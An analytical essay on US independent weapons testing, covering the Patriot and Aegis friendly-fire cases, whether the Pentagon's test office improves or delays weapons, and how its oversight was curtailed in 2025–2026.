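The battery also sends the object a coded radio query, a method called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A friendly aircraft should reply automatically. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may not reply if its equipment has failed.

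Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how crews came to use the system's automatic mode. In this mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize the shot. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use this mode. That changed after crews used it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step.

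### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the aircraft began to descend, its flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, sent an identification friend-or-foe query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

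The British inquiry found several causes. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms.

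Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before firing. Soon afterwards, a battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

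The computer was wrong both times, but the people made different mistakes. The crew that fired on the Tornado followed their rules in accepting a false label. The officer in the F/A-18 case misunderstood how the machine would respond to the order. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the interceptor in flight, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

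In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Because there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits, this largely ended Patriot's role in the war.

Patriot had otherwise done its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable success. A test that used only enemy missiles would have given Patriot a very good result, which would have been accurate for that task.

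### What the Army already knew

These problems had appeared before. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said the board "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. After anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 war, Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but the Army did not take the advice. Some later operational tests produced the same kinds of incident, yet the Army reduced crews' training and experience.

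The F/A-18's false missile track was harder to foresee. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that these "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The initial operational test of the newest version, PAC-3, was unlikely to reveal this interference between batteries. The test office's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* reports that testers had only one flight simulator, so they could test only one battery at a time.

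After the war, the test office asked for one or two more simulators and for tests during large exercises with many types of aircraft. It repeated the request a year later in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* and specified that the simulated targets should include friendly aircraft.

The Army added checks before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, and that similar incidents still happened in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. So testers could find this problem when they surprised the crew. The Army had more trouble acting on what they found, because the remedy was longer training and longer postings for operators.

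### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis combines a ship's radar, computers and displays so that the crew can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles towards them. After the airliner was destroyed, the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* pointed out that the Navy had designed Aegis for battles with Soviet forces in the open ocean, not for use around busy commercial air routes.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when a passenger Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that warplanes also used. The Airbus flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. The Vincennes shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

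The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the radar data were accurate. The airliner was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when Rogers gave the order, but one crew member had reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others believed the same. Another operator had identified it as an F-14 fighter after picking up a military IFF signal. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had left the equipment pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas, so the signal may have come from another aircraft. Aegis did not make this identification, because the Navy had never intended it to recognise aircraft types.

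People made these errors, but the equipment made at least one of them easier to make. The displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper. According to *Machine Failing*, the engineer Matt Jaffe had argued for an indicator that would show this in the 1970s, while working for RCA, the contractor that built Aegis. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the written requirements included only one meeting of a few hours.

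*Machine Failing* also describes a reconstruction in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If the crew then asked about the old number, they would have received an accurate altitude for the American aircraft instead of the airliner's. This would explain why several people believed the airliner was descending, but the reconstruction is not certain.

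It is also unclear how much the altitude report mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it probably didn't settle the decision, because the aircraft was unidentified, approaching and silent in the middle of a battle. If so, a better display might not have saved the airliner. The chairman still recommended showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

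GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), published three weeks after the attack but based on fieldwork done before it, criticised the realism of earlier Aegis tests. It found that crews could work out roughly when a simulated attack would come, from which direction, and with what kind of drone. For example, support aircraft scattered radar-confusing chaff and left the area before each jamming test, and safety rules forced the drones to approach from a predictable sector. Navy testers replied that advance warning was irrelevant because Aegis could run fully automatically. But the Navy left identification to people, and the worst mistakes on the Vincennes were in identification.

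The test office had also been too generous about the tests. In March 1986 it wrote to Denny Smith, a Republican congressman from Oregon who often criticised Aegis, that they had been as realistic as safety and equipment allowed. GAO found that the letter left out or blurred several limitations. After the attack, Smith, a former Air Force pilot, told the Los Angeles Times that the only certain way to identify an aircraft was to send a pilot to look at it.

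In its unclassified report, GAO criticised the lack of surprise in the tests but did not discuss civilian traffic. Better surprise attacks would have made the tests harder, but they might not have revealed the danger to an airliner, because a crew that fires at everything gets a perfect score when every approaching object is a target. To see whether a crew would make the Vincennes crew's mistake, testers would have had to include aircraft that it should not shoot at.

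### What a better test would have measured

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine reported | An anti-radiation missile (wrong) | A ballistic missile (wrong) | Position and altitude (right) |
| What people did | Accepted the label and followed the rules | Gave an order that caused an unintended launch | Took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter |
| How the design contributed | Overly broad criteria | Automatic firing once launchers were ready | No sign of whether the aircraft was climbing |

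The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. At that rate, and if flights are independent, a test with 500 friendly flights would have about a 2 percent chance of producing at least one friendly shootdown. Testers would need about 61,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

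No one could afford that many real flights, which is a good reason to use simulators. Testers can also count smaller errors. If the computer mislabeled 100 friendly aircraft for every one that a battery shot down (an invented ratio), the same 500 flights would have about a 91 percent chance of revealing at least one wrong label. The failures of Mode 4 in training exercises were this kind of early warning.

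Testers also need to know how often operators accept a wrong label. Suppose a simulator presents 2,000 friendly aircraft and the computer labels 20 of them as missiles, so it is right 99 percent of the time. One crew questions 18 of the false labels and would shoot down two aircraft, while another questions only two and would shoot down 18. The computer's accuracy is the same for both crews. The test must include real threats too, since a crew could avoid shooting down any friendly aircraft by never firing. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the system could be overwhelmed in a heavy missile attack.

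It is hard to test realistically how crews handle false alarms. If the alarms come every few minutes, the crew will expect them, but if they are as rare as in war, the crew may go through days of testing without one. Testers also need to measure the effects of boredom. After the 2003 incidents, the general in charge of Army air defense training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". GAO had already found in 1988 that some weapon tests strained crews' endurance less than their missions would.

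Running for long periods can also expose faults in machines. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error had made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but did not prioritize it because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

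Testing with ordinary crews is necessary but may not be enough. GAO found unusually skilled crews in tests of four of the six weapons it reviewed, though not in the Aegis tests. Patriot crews in 2003 had completed the Army's training, but much of it was rote drills. A test that repeats those drills will make even a typical crew look better prepared than it is.

### How far the comparison carries over to learned systems

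The comparison with AI is strongest for the operators. A soldier with one minute to judge a label has much the same problem whether the label came from a programmer's rule or a trained model. Real targets are also scarce in both cases. The reconnaissance drone in the earlier example watched a road with 40 civilian vehicles for every armoured one, and Patriot's operators faced a far higher ratio of non-targets to targets.

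The cause of an error is easier to find when a system follows written rules. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria and say that they were too broad for Iraq. A learned system usually has no such list to read, which is one reason it is harder to test. But the written criteria did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down. Someone could have compared them with Iraq's known missiles before the war, and either nobody did or nobody acted on it. Reading the classification rules alone would not have revealed the false track in the F/A-18 case either, because it came from radars interfering with one another.

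A learned classifier might also have told a Tornado from a missile more reliably than Patriot's criteria did, but this could make the operators worse at catching the remaining errors. Hawley notes that long periods without a failure make crews complacent and less likely to check the system. Testers would therefore have to measure the crew's performance again with the new classifier, even if it made fewer mistakes.

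## Does independent testing improve weapons, and does it delay them?

The Sergeant York and the Predator became well known because their cases were unusual, so they cannot show how often independent testing helps. Reviews of many programs are a better guide, and they show that the test office makes tests more thorough and that the services fix some of the faults it finds. Operational testing accounts for about 1 percent of a program's cost on average, and problems in conducting the tests are seldom the only cause of a delay. But nobody has measured how much worse weapons would be without the test office, and the office itself wrote the best-known studies of delay.

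### What the test office changed

Five years after Congress created the office, GAO reviewed its work on six weapon systems in *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988), the report that criticised the Aegis tests. GAO found that testing under the office's supervision was still too weak to establish whether weapons were effective and suitable. The results also tended to overstate how well the weapons would probably perform in combat. GAO concluded that the office had some effect on the tests but very little on major production decisions.

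The office was having more effect by 1997, when GAO examined 13 weapon systems and recorded what the office had changed in each test program.

| Effect of the test office | Programs, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| More realistic tests | 9 |
| More testing | 8 |
| Better collection or analysis of data | 7 |
| Further operational tests after the first one | 6 |
| A conclusion that differed from the service's | 5 |

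GAO picked the 13 systems to cover different services and stages of development, so the counts may not hold for the 200 or so other programs the office oversaw. The counts also measure changes to tests, not to weapons. In at least two programs, though, GAO traced a repair to a test that the office had demanded or supported.

One was the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that soldiers carry. The office insisted that troops carry it a realistic distance before firing, and some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube. The Army traced the failure to a badly designed pin and wiring assembly, which it then redesigned. The office shares the credit with the Army's own test agency, which had also pressed for this test.

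The other was the M1A2 tank, whose turret sometimes moved without a command and whose machine gun sometimes fired by accident. After the 1993 test, the Army's testers still judged the tank suitable, but the test office did not. The Army called further tests unnecessary, but the Secretary of Defense required them. The safety problems appeared again in 1995, but testers saw none of them in 1996, after more design changes. The Pentagon had approved full-rate production despite the office's adverse finding. Such a finding can therefore lead to a better weapon even when officials override it, as long as someone insists on testing the repairs.

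Service testers often complained that the office wanted too many tests, but nearly all of those GAO interviewed supported having the office. Some said it was easier to take an unpopular position when the office separately took the same one.

### How often weapons fail

*Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014), a Military.com article, reports that the share of weapons that met their reliability requirements in operational tests fell from almost 64 percent in fiscal years 1985 to 1996 to 56 percent (75 of 135 systems) in 1997 to 2013. That share should have risen if independent testing had steadily made weapons better.

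The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) found that about half of the programs that had completed initial operational testing since 2000 had fallen short on effectiveness, suitability or both. Suitability was the bigger problem. Across 264 Navy tests between 1999 and May 2007, testers found 85.6 percent of programs effective but only 67.4 percent suitable. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008) put the suitability failure rate as high as 80 percent for some types of equipment. Poor suitability is expensive because operating and maintaining a system accounts for two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost.

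The board put most of the blame on decisions that program offices and the services had made long before the operational test. Until the mid-1990s, programs commonly tested for reliability from the start of development and fixed each fault as it appeared. Most then dropped this practice, while Congress and the services cut the staff who knew how to do it. The number of soldiers in the Army's developmental testing fell from 1,836 to 61. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) later warned that cutting testing and similar functions too far was "a false efficiency" and a mistake the department had made before.

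Program offices usually knew about the faults before the operational test. The board found that major suitability problems had rarely delayed the start of an operational test. According to DiPetto, a Pentagon official for developmental testing, tight schedules and budgets often kept programs from either repairing a weapon before its test or postponing the test. In these programs, outsiders learned about the faults from the operational test. That information is useful to Congress, but it comes too late for a cheap repair. The board concluded that no amount of testing could make up for neglecting reliability from the beginning of a program.

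The falling pass rate is weak evidence against the test office, because weapons also became more complex over these years and tests may have become harder.

### The complaint that testing is slow and redundant

Acquisition officials and reformers have long argued that operational testing takes too long, repeats work and holds weapons to requirements that no longer matter, and each complaint has some support.

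Officials told GAO that the test office could take a long time to approve a test plan. Sometimes the office's staff agreed to a plan after months of work and their superiors then rejected it (GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015)). A rejection shortly before a scheduled test may leave the program with troops and equipment waiting.

The Defense Science Board found that many operational testers accepted only data from their own tests, although they could have used much of the developmental test data. Developmental and operational testers also planned separately, which lengthened schedules and raised costs. But data from one weapon do not always apply to another. The Army wanted to use results from live-fire tests of the Abrams tank to judge a bridge-laying vehicle built on the same chassis. The test office objected that the vehicle had a different crew size and centre of gravity, which could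 affect whether the crew survived an attack.

The P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft meant to hunt submarines, illustrates the complaint about requirements. About a month before its operational test, the Navy postponed the aircraft's ability to search wide areas for submarines because a better search system was on the way. The test office still reported that the aircraft could not carry out every submarine-hunting task in its original plan. Navy officials thought this was unfair. Their decision to wait was reasonable, but Congress also needed to know that the aircraft could not yet search wide areas for submarines.

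In its annual report for fiscal year 2012, the test office itself complained that a weapon can meet many of its written requirements and still fail its users. Sometimes the service wants to relax a requirement. For example, the office noticed that the Army's new Paladin howitzer had too little protection against the roadside bombs it was supposed to face. According to GAO, the Army responded by deciding that the howitzer would travel only on cleared routes. The office argued that recent combat experience showed this was unrealistic, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the Army to develop armour for the underside. Five sets of the armour for testing would cost about $1.6 million.

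### What testing costs and how much it delays

The best available cost figure comes from the test office, which studied 78 recent programs in 2011 and found that operational testing added about 1 percent, on average, to the cost of developing and buying a system. GAO repeated the figure but noted that testing can take up much of a program's budget in the years when it takes place. Suppose the reconnaissance drone program costs $2 billion in total and its operational test costs $20 million. If the program has only $50 million left for development that year, the test takes 40 percent of it, so the manager will see the test as much more than a 1 percent expense.

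In 2011 the test office also studied why programs are delayed. It examined 67 major programs with long delays or cost overruns large enough to require a notice to Congress. By its count, 56 of them had performance problems in developmental or operational testing. Eight had trouble running the test itself, and only one of these had no other cause of delay. Its test was delayed because the unit due to take part had deployed.

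The test office's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) extended the analysis to 115 programs. Problems with running the test contributed to delays in 26 of them (23 percent) but were never the only cause. The most common cause was a performance problem that testers had discovered. Gilmore, the office's director at the time, had also pointed to a study of cancelled Army programs, on which the Army had spent more than $1 billion a year since 1996. That study did not list testing among the reasons the programs failed.

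The test office stood to benefit from these results. Inside Defense, a trade publication, noted that the 2014 analysis could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The method also has weaknesses that favour the office, though the office's interest alone does not make the counts wrong.

The analysts recorded which causes of delay were present, but not how much delay each one caused. A draft update, the test office's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), lists a ten-year delay in handing the THAAD missile defense system to the Army and marks all five categories of cause as present. Problems with running tests might have accounted for a month of that delay or for several years.

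The categories also have no clear place for delays caused by excessive testing. The category for trouble running a test covers problems like missing equipment and faulty instruments. If the office demands 60 missile shots where 20 would do, the extra months might count as a scheduling problem. If a weapon fails a requirement that its users no longer care about, the delay counts as a performance problem.

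The office mainly argues that faults cause delays and testing merely reveals them. This is partly a matter of wording, because a delay can depend on both. Suppose the drone's camera mount jams in the operational test and the repair takes eight months. The Army would have avoided the wait if the mount had worked or if nobody had run the test. Without the test, soldiers would have received a flawed drone eight months earlier, which might have been better or worse for them than having none. In another 2014 paper, the test office said more carefully that acquisition officials decide whether a repair is worth the delay.

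Some evidence comes from people with less reason to defend the testing office. In 2011 the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered an independent assessment in response to complaints about testing. According to GAO, the assessment found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, costs or delays to programs.

GAO then asked service officials which of the 454 programs the office oversaw between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 had involved serious disputes with it. They named 42, or about 9 percent. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and found that the office had valid concerns in every one. Most ended, or seemed likely to end, in the office's favour at limited cost.

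The other three were expensive or threatened a significant delay:

| Program | What the test office wanted | Likely cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| DDG-51 Flight III destroyer | An uncrewed ship on which to test its defenses against missiles | $320 million to $470 million, of which the Navy might recover about $230 million |
| F-35 fighter | Better equipment to imitate enemy radars and defenses | About $491 million, from outside the F-35 budget |
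| CVN 78 aircraft carrier | An underwater explosion test before its first deployment | One to six months |

The F-35 equipment could also serve other aircraft, so one test should not bear its full cost. But the case shows why an average based on each program's costs may leave out some of the spending that realistic testing requires.

Over the same five years, the office approved 620 test plans and strategies and rejected 14. The services chose which disputes to report to GAO and had good reason to include the serious ones, so GAO probably missed few open disputes. But a program manager who needs the director's approval may agree to extra tests without objecting, and a count of disputes would not include those tests. POGO therefore went a little too far in treating GAO's review as proof that industry critics were wrong about cost and delay.

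### Why the numbers cannot settle the question

To measure the effect of independent testing, researchers would need to compare similar weapons that did and did not go through it. The law requires it for every major program, so there are hardly any suitable weapons that did not. The test office's delay studies include only programs that ran into trouble, so they cannot show whether programs with more testing are more likely to be late.

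The test office removed about 100 programs from its oversight list in 2025. Comparing them with the programs that remain may not show the effect of oversight, because officials chose which programs to drop and the two groups probably differ in other ways. There will also be less independent evidence about how well the dropped programs' weapons work.

Another difficulty is that managers may fix faults because they expect a test. GAO acknowledged this in 1997, when it called the office's deterrent effect "unquantifiable". The table below uses invented numbers for 100 programs to show how much this could matter.

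| | If testing matters a lot | If testing matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that would have a serious fault if nobody expected a test | 50 | 20 |
| Faults that managers repair early because they expect a test | 30 | 0 |
| Faults that the test finds | 20 | 20 |
| Faults that the services repair after the test | 10 | 10 |
| Later repairs that they would have made anyway | 0 | 10 |
| Faulty weapons that testing prevents | 40 | 0 |

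The published results would be the same in both cases, with 20 failures and ten repairs, yet testing prevents 40 faulty weapons in one case and none in the other. The real effect is presumably between these two, since the Javelin and M1A2 repairs followed tests that the services had not all wanted, while the Defense Science Board found managers who knew about faults and went into the test anyway.

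Researchers could learn more by following individual faults. In fiscal year 2015, for instance, the test office listed 48 programs with significant problems in early testing. Researchers could check which of those problems the programs fixed before the operational test, and ask the engineers why. The engineers' answers would not be conclusive, but they would be better evidence than pass rates.

### Testing earlier

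Both sides agree that finding faults late is expensive, so several reformers have proposed testing sooner and more often. In 2024 the Defense Science Board, which the Pentagon had asked for ways to make testing faster and more efficient, called for continuous development and testing. In December 2025 GAO compared Pentagon test policies with the methods of leading companies and made a similar case. It called a test that reveals a fault the "canary in the coal mine", because the fault usually reflects unrealistic plans that the program made years before.

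GAO wanted the Pentagon and the services to require the companies' methods. If testers help write the acquisition strategy, they can make sure the contract gives them the contractor's data and computer models. Air Force testers told GAO that negotiations over these had sometimes taken an extra year. The repeated tests would use "digital twins", computer models that engineers keep updating with data from the real product. Each program would also agree in writing with its users on how they will give feedback.

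For the drone, soldiers would try an early version in dust, the contractor would change the camera mount, and the soldiers would try it again, all before production starts. Testers could use the digital twin to try many more combinations of weather and terrain than they could test in flight. The final operational test might then be shorter and reveal fewer unexpected problems.

The Pentagon and the services gave mixed responses to the 13 recommendations:

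| Who responded | Agreed | Partly agreed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Air Force | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Navy | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pentagon, on its test policies | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Pentagon, on its acquisition policies | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the agreement was limited. The Air Force said its existing policy already met much of what GAO wanted, which GAO disputed. The Pentagon accepted that testers should help write acquisition strategies but said its test policies could not require this until its acquisition policies did. The Navy refused to require agreements with users because, under its policy, programs were already supposed to consult people in the fleet. GAO replied that consulting them about what to test was not the same as collecting their opinions throughout the process.

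The Pentagon and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO said it had not meant to, and revised the report to explain that delays have several causes, including faults that programs discover late. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies by the end of that year and its acquisition policies by January 2028.

The evidence that these changes would work is encouraging but limited. GAO looked at only eight weapon programs, which it did not choose to be representative. This part of its study found that programs were not following the practices, but did not show what would happen if they did. A 2020 GAO comparison offers more direct evidence. Programs that had tested an integrated prototype by their main design review later had less schedule growth than programs that had not, by roughly 30 percentage points or more.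 However, easier programs may have been more likely to have a prototype ready in time, which could explain the difference. The comparison also covers early testing by anyone, not just by independent testers.

Earlier involvement could also make testers less independent. In the 1990s the Pentagon put the test office's staff on teams with program managers to settle problems early. One staff member told GAO about being the only person to disagree in a meeting of 30 people trying to reach a consensus. The Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the office join these teams without a vote, so that nobody could later treat a team's decision as the office's own.

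## How can a test office be weakened while its legal mandate stands?

The law sets the test office's duties, but the Secretary of Defense controls most of what the office needs to carry them out, including its staff, contracts and secure rooms. A Secretary can therefore prevent much of the office's work without asking Congress to change the law. Officials can also take programs off the oversight list, buy weapons through routes the office is not required to oversee, restrict its reports, or leave it without a confirmed director. Some of this had happened before 2025, but nearly all of it happened together in 2025 and 2026.

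### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon’s weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*, the order also gave contractors seven days to leave and barred the office from asking for any of them back for 60 days.

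Hegseth later made a broader argument for speed in a November 2025 speech, quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". A delayed weapon protects nobody until it arrives, so it can make sense to risk wasting some money to get it sooner. But operational testing is the main way to find out how much risk a new weapon poses to the troops who use it. With less testing, the Pentagon will find it harder to tell whether it has reduced that risk.

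The promised saving is also small, about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon proposed for 2027. If the smaller office misses one serious fault in a large program, the repair could easily cost more than a year's saving.

### Staff and senior posts

GAO reviewed the reorganisation in June 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. GAO's breakdown by area lists 89 posts.

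| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber group had recovered almost completely by January 2026, while the land warfare group still had only about a quarter of its former posts.

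By a rough calculation that leaves out the front office, the office had 3.7 programs per post before the order, with 72 posts for about 265 programs. In June 2025, before it shortened the oversight list, it had 23 posts, or about 11.5 programs per post. By January 2026, it had 38 posts for 173 programs, or 4.6 per post. The workload had returned close to its old level largely because the office had stopped overseeing about 90 programs. With the old list, each post would have had about seven.

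The calculation leaves out the contractors who used to help and treats all staff as interchangeable. The office's action officers, who each assess particular programs, told GAO they had been given more programs, programs in fields they did not know, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, and an officer who knows tanks may not notice that a test used the wrong kind of jammer.

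The order also removed the senior civilians who had served as deputy directors, and action officers took over their roles on top of their existing work. According to Defense News, the deputies' rank had given them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. The director cannot attend every meeting, and a middle-ranking official will find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is too weak. The senior deputies had also kept the office running when directors changed.

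GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. The office also created a technical director's post and a group for space and strategic warfare. Some functions may well have been redundant, but a function can be useful even if no statute requires it. For example, a Pentagon directive makes the office responsible for a program that develops tools for matching weapons to targets.

The office was still issuing critical reports after the order. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans that year and published 28 evaluations of weapons and other systems. It found 4 of 11 systems effective (36 percent) and 3 of 13 suitable (23 percent), compared with 53 and 48 percent over the previous nine years. These samples are too small to show that weapons had become worse, but nothing in them suggests that the office had become lenient. However, about two-thirds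 of the fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, came before the order.

GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case where this had happened. Such cases could take years to appear, and they would be harder to recognise because fewer people would have recorded the faults.

### Outside experts, data and secure rooms

Much of the test office's expertise came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), whose staff helped analyse tests. IDA also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When the order stopped IDA's work, it disrupted the office's access to the data for about two months, GAO found.

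The interruption came while action officers were taking over programs from colleagues who had lost their jobs. If one of them had inherited the reconnaissance drone, that officer would have needed the earlier test records to learn that dust had jammed the camera mount and to check whether anyone had fixed it. The director's legal right to Pentagon data was of little use while the office could not get into the system that held the records. GAO raised the possibility of a Pentagon-run data repository, so that stopping one contract could not cut off access again.

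The office also lost some of its secure workspace. An August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quotes GAO's finding that this made it harder to oversee classified programs (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). An action officer may be cleared and authorized to see a report but have nowhere to read it. Weaker oversight matters more for secret weapons because journalists and outside experts cannot make up for it.

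### A shorter oversight list

The oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. POGO gives a lower figure of 152 because it counts only programs whose operational testing the office oversees, while GAO's 173 also includes those listed only for live-fire testing.

Not every removal meant that a weapon escaped scrutiny. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled others, and the office had merged some entries or decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The list was longer in fiscal year 2009, when it had 322 programs, including 44 large computer systems. But it stayed between 237 and 266 programs from 2021 to 2024, so a fall of more than a third in one year was unusual.

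Completed testing does not easily explain some removals from oversight. In an October 2025 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), Warren and Norcross pointed to the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace some Black Hawk helicopters. The test office stopped overseeing the aircraft's operational testing while the Army was trying to speed up the program before testing was complete. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reports that the test office also dropped operational-test oversight of the XM7, the Army's new rifle.

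On 5 August 2025 the office's temporary head, Carroll Quade, sent Warren a list of 251 programs. Congress learned of the change two days later, when the office posted a new list, dated 31 July, with 94 fewer programs. The Pentagon had not told Warren and Norcross about the cut. They suspected that it had deliberately sent them outdated information, though it could also have been a clerical mistake.

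A program that leaves the list still has to be tested, but it no longer needs the director's approval for its test strategy. The U.S. Code now gives the director access to approved test plans throughout the armed forces for independent review. This could help with programs that are off the list if the office has staff available to read the plans, but the director would see them only after someone else had approved them.

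### Avoiding tests through the middle-tier pathway

In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs on the middle-tier pathway, or about 14 percent. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 so that the office could oversee more of them. The problem predates the staff cuts. In March 2019 the services had 35 unclassified middle-tier programs, some worth billions of dollars, and GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully decided how to oversee them.

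The law does not require the office to oversee middle-tier programs. The director may add them, but doing so is a non-statutory function, the kind Hegseth told the office to eliminate.

Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. If the Army suspected that its reconnaissance drone would fail in dust, for example, it could use this pathway to hold an operational demonstration instead of the full test. If the drone were not on the oversight list, an acquisition official would approve the demonstration plan. The Army could then field thousands of drones without an outside opinion on whether they worked.

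GAO reported this as a concern but gave no example of a service choosing the pathway for this reason. The services also have a legitimate reason to use the pathway, because it is faster. Some of the programs are prototypes that will move to another pathway and face a full test later, so the office does not need to oversee all 110. It would be more useful to know how many of the other 95 or so are expensive and about to go straight to troops.

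### Restricted reports

On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers now officially need an access card, which the Pentagon issues to military and government staff and some contractors.

The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. This concern is reasonable, because an AI model can read 25 long reports in minutes, and facts that are harmless separately may be revealing together. But the reports were online before the links were removed, so a foreign government could already have downloaded them. On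 17 August, POGO found that many of the files still opened at their exact addresses, and it linked to them from its own site. Removing the links therefore hindered the American public more than it hindered foreign intelligence services.

The policy would matter more for future reports, which adversaries do not yet have. A defense official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those reports would be public. POGO argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. The director must give Congress an annual report free of restrictions, and a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

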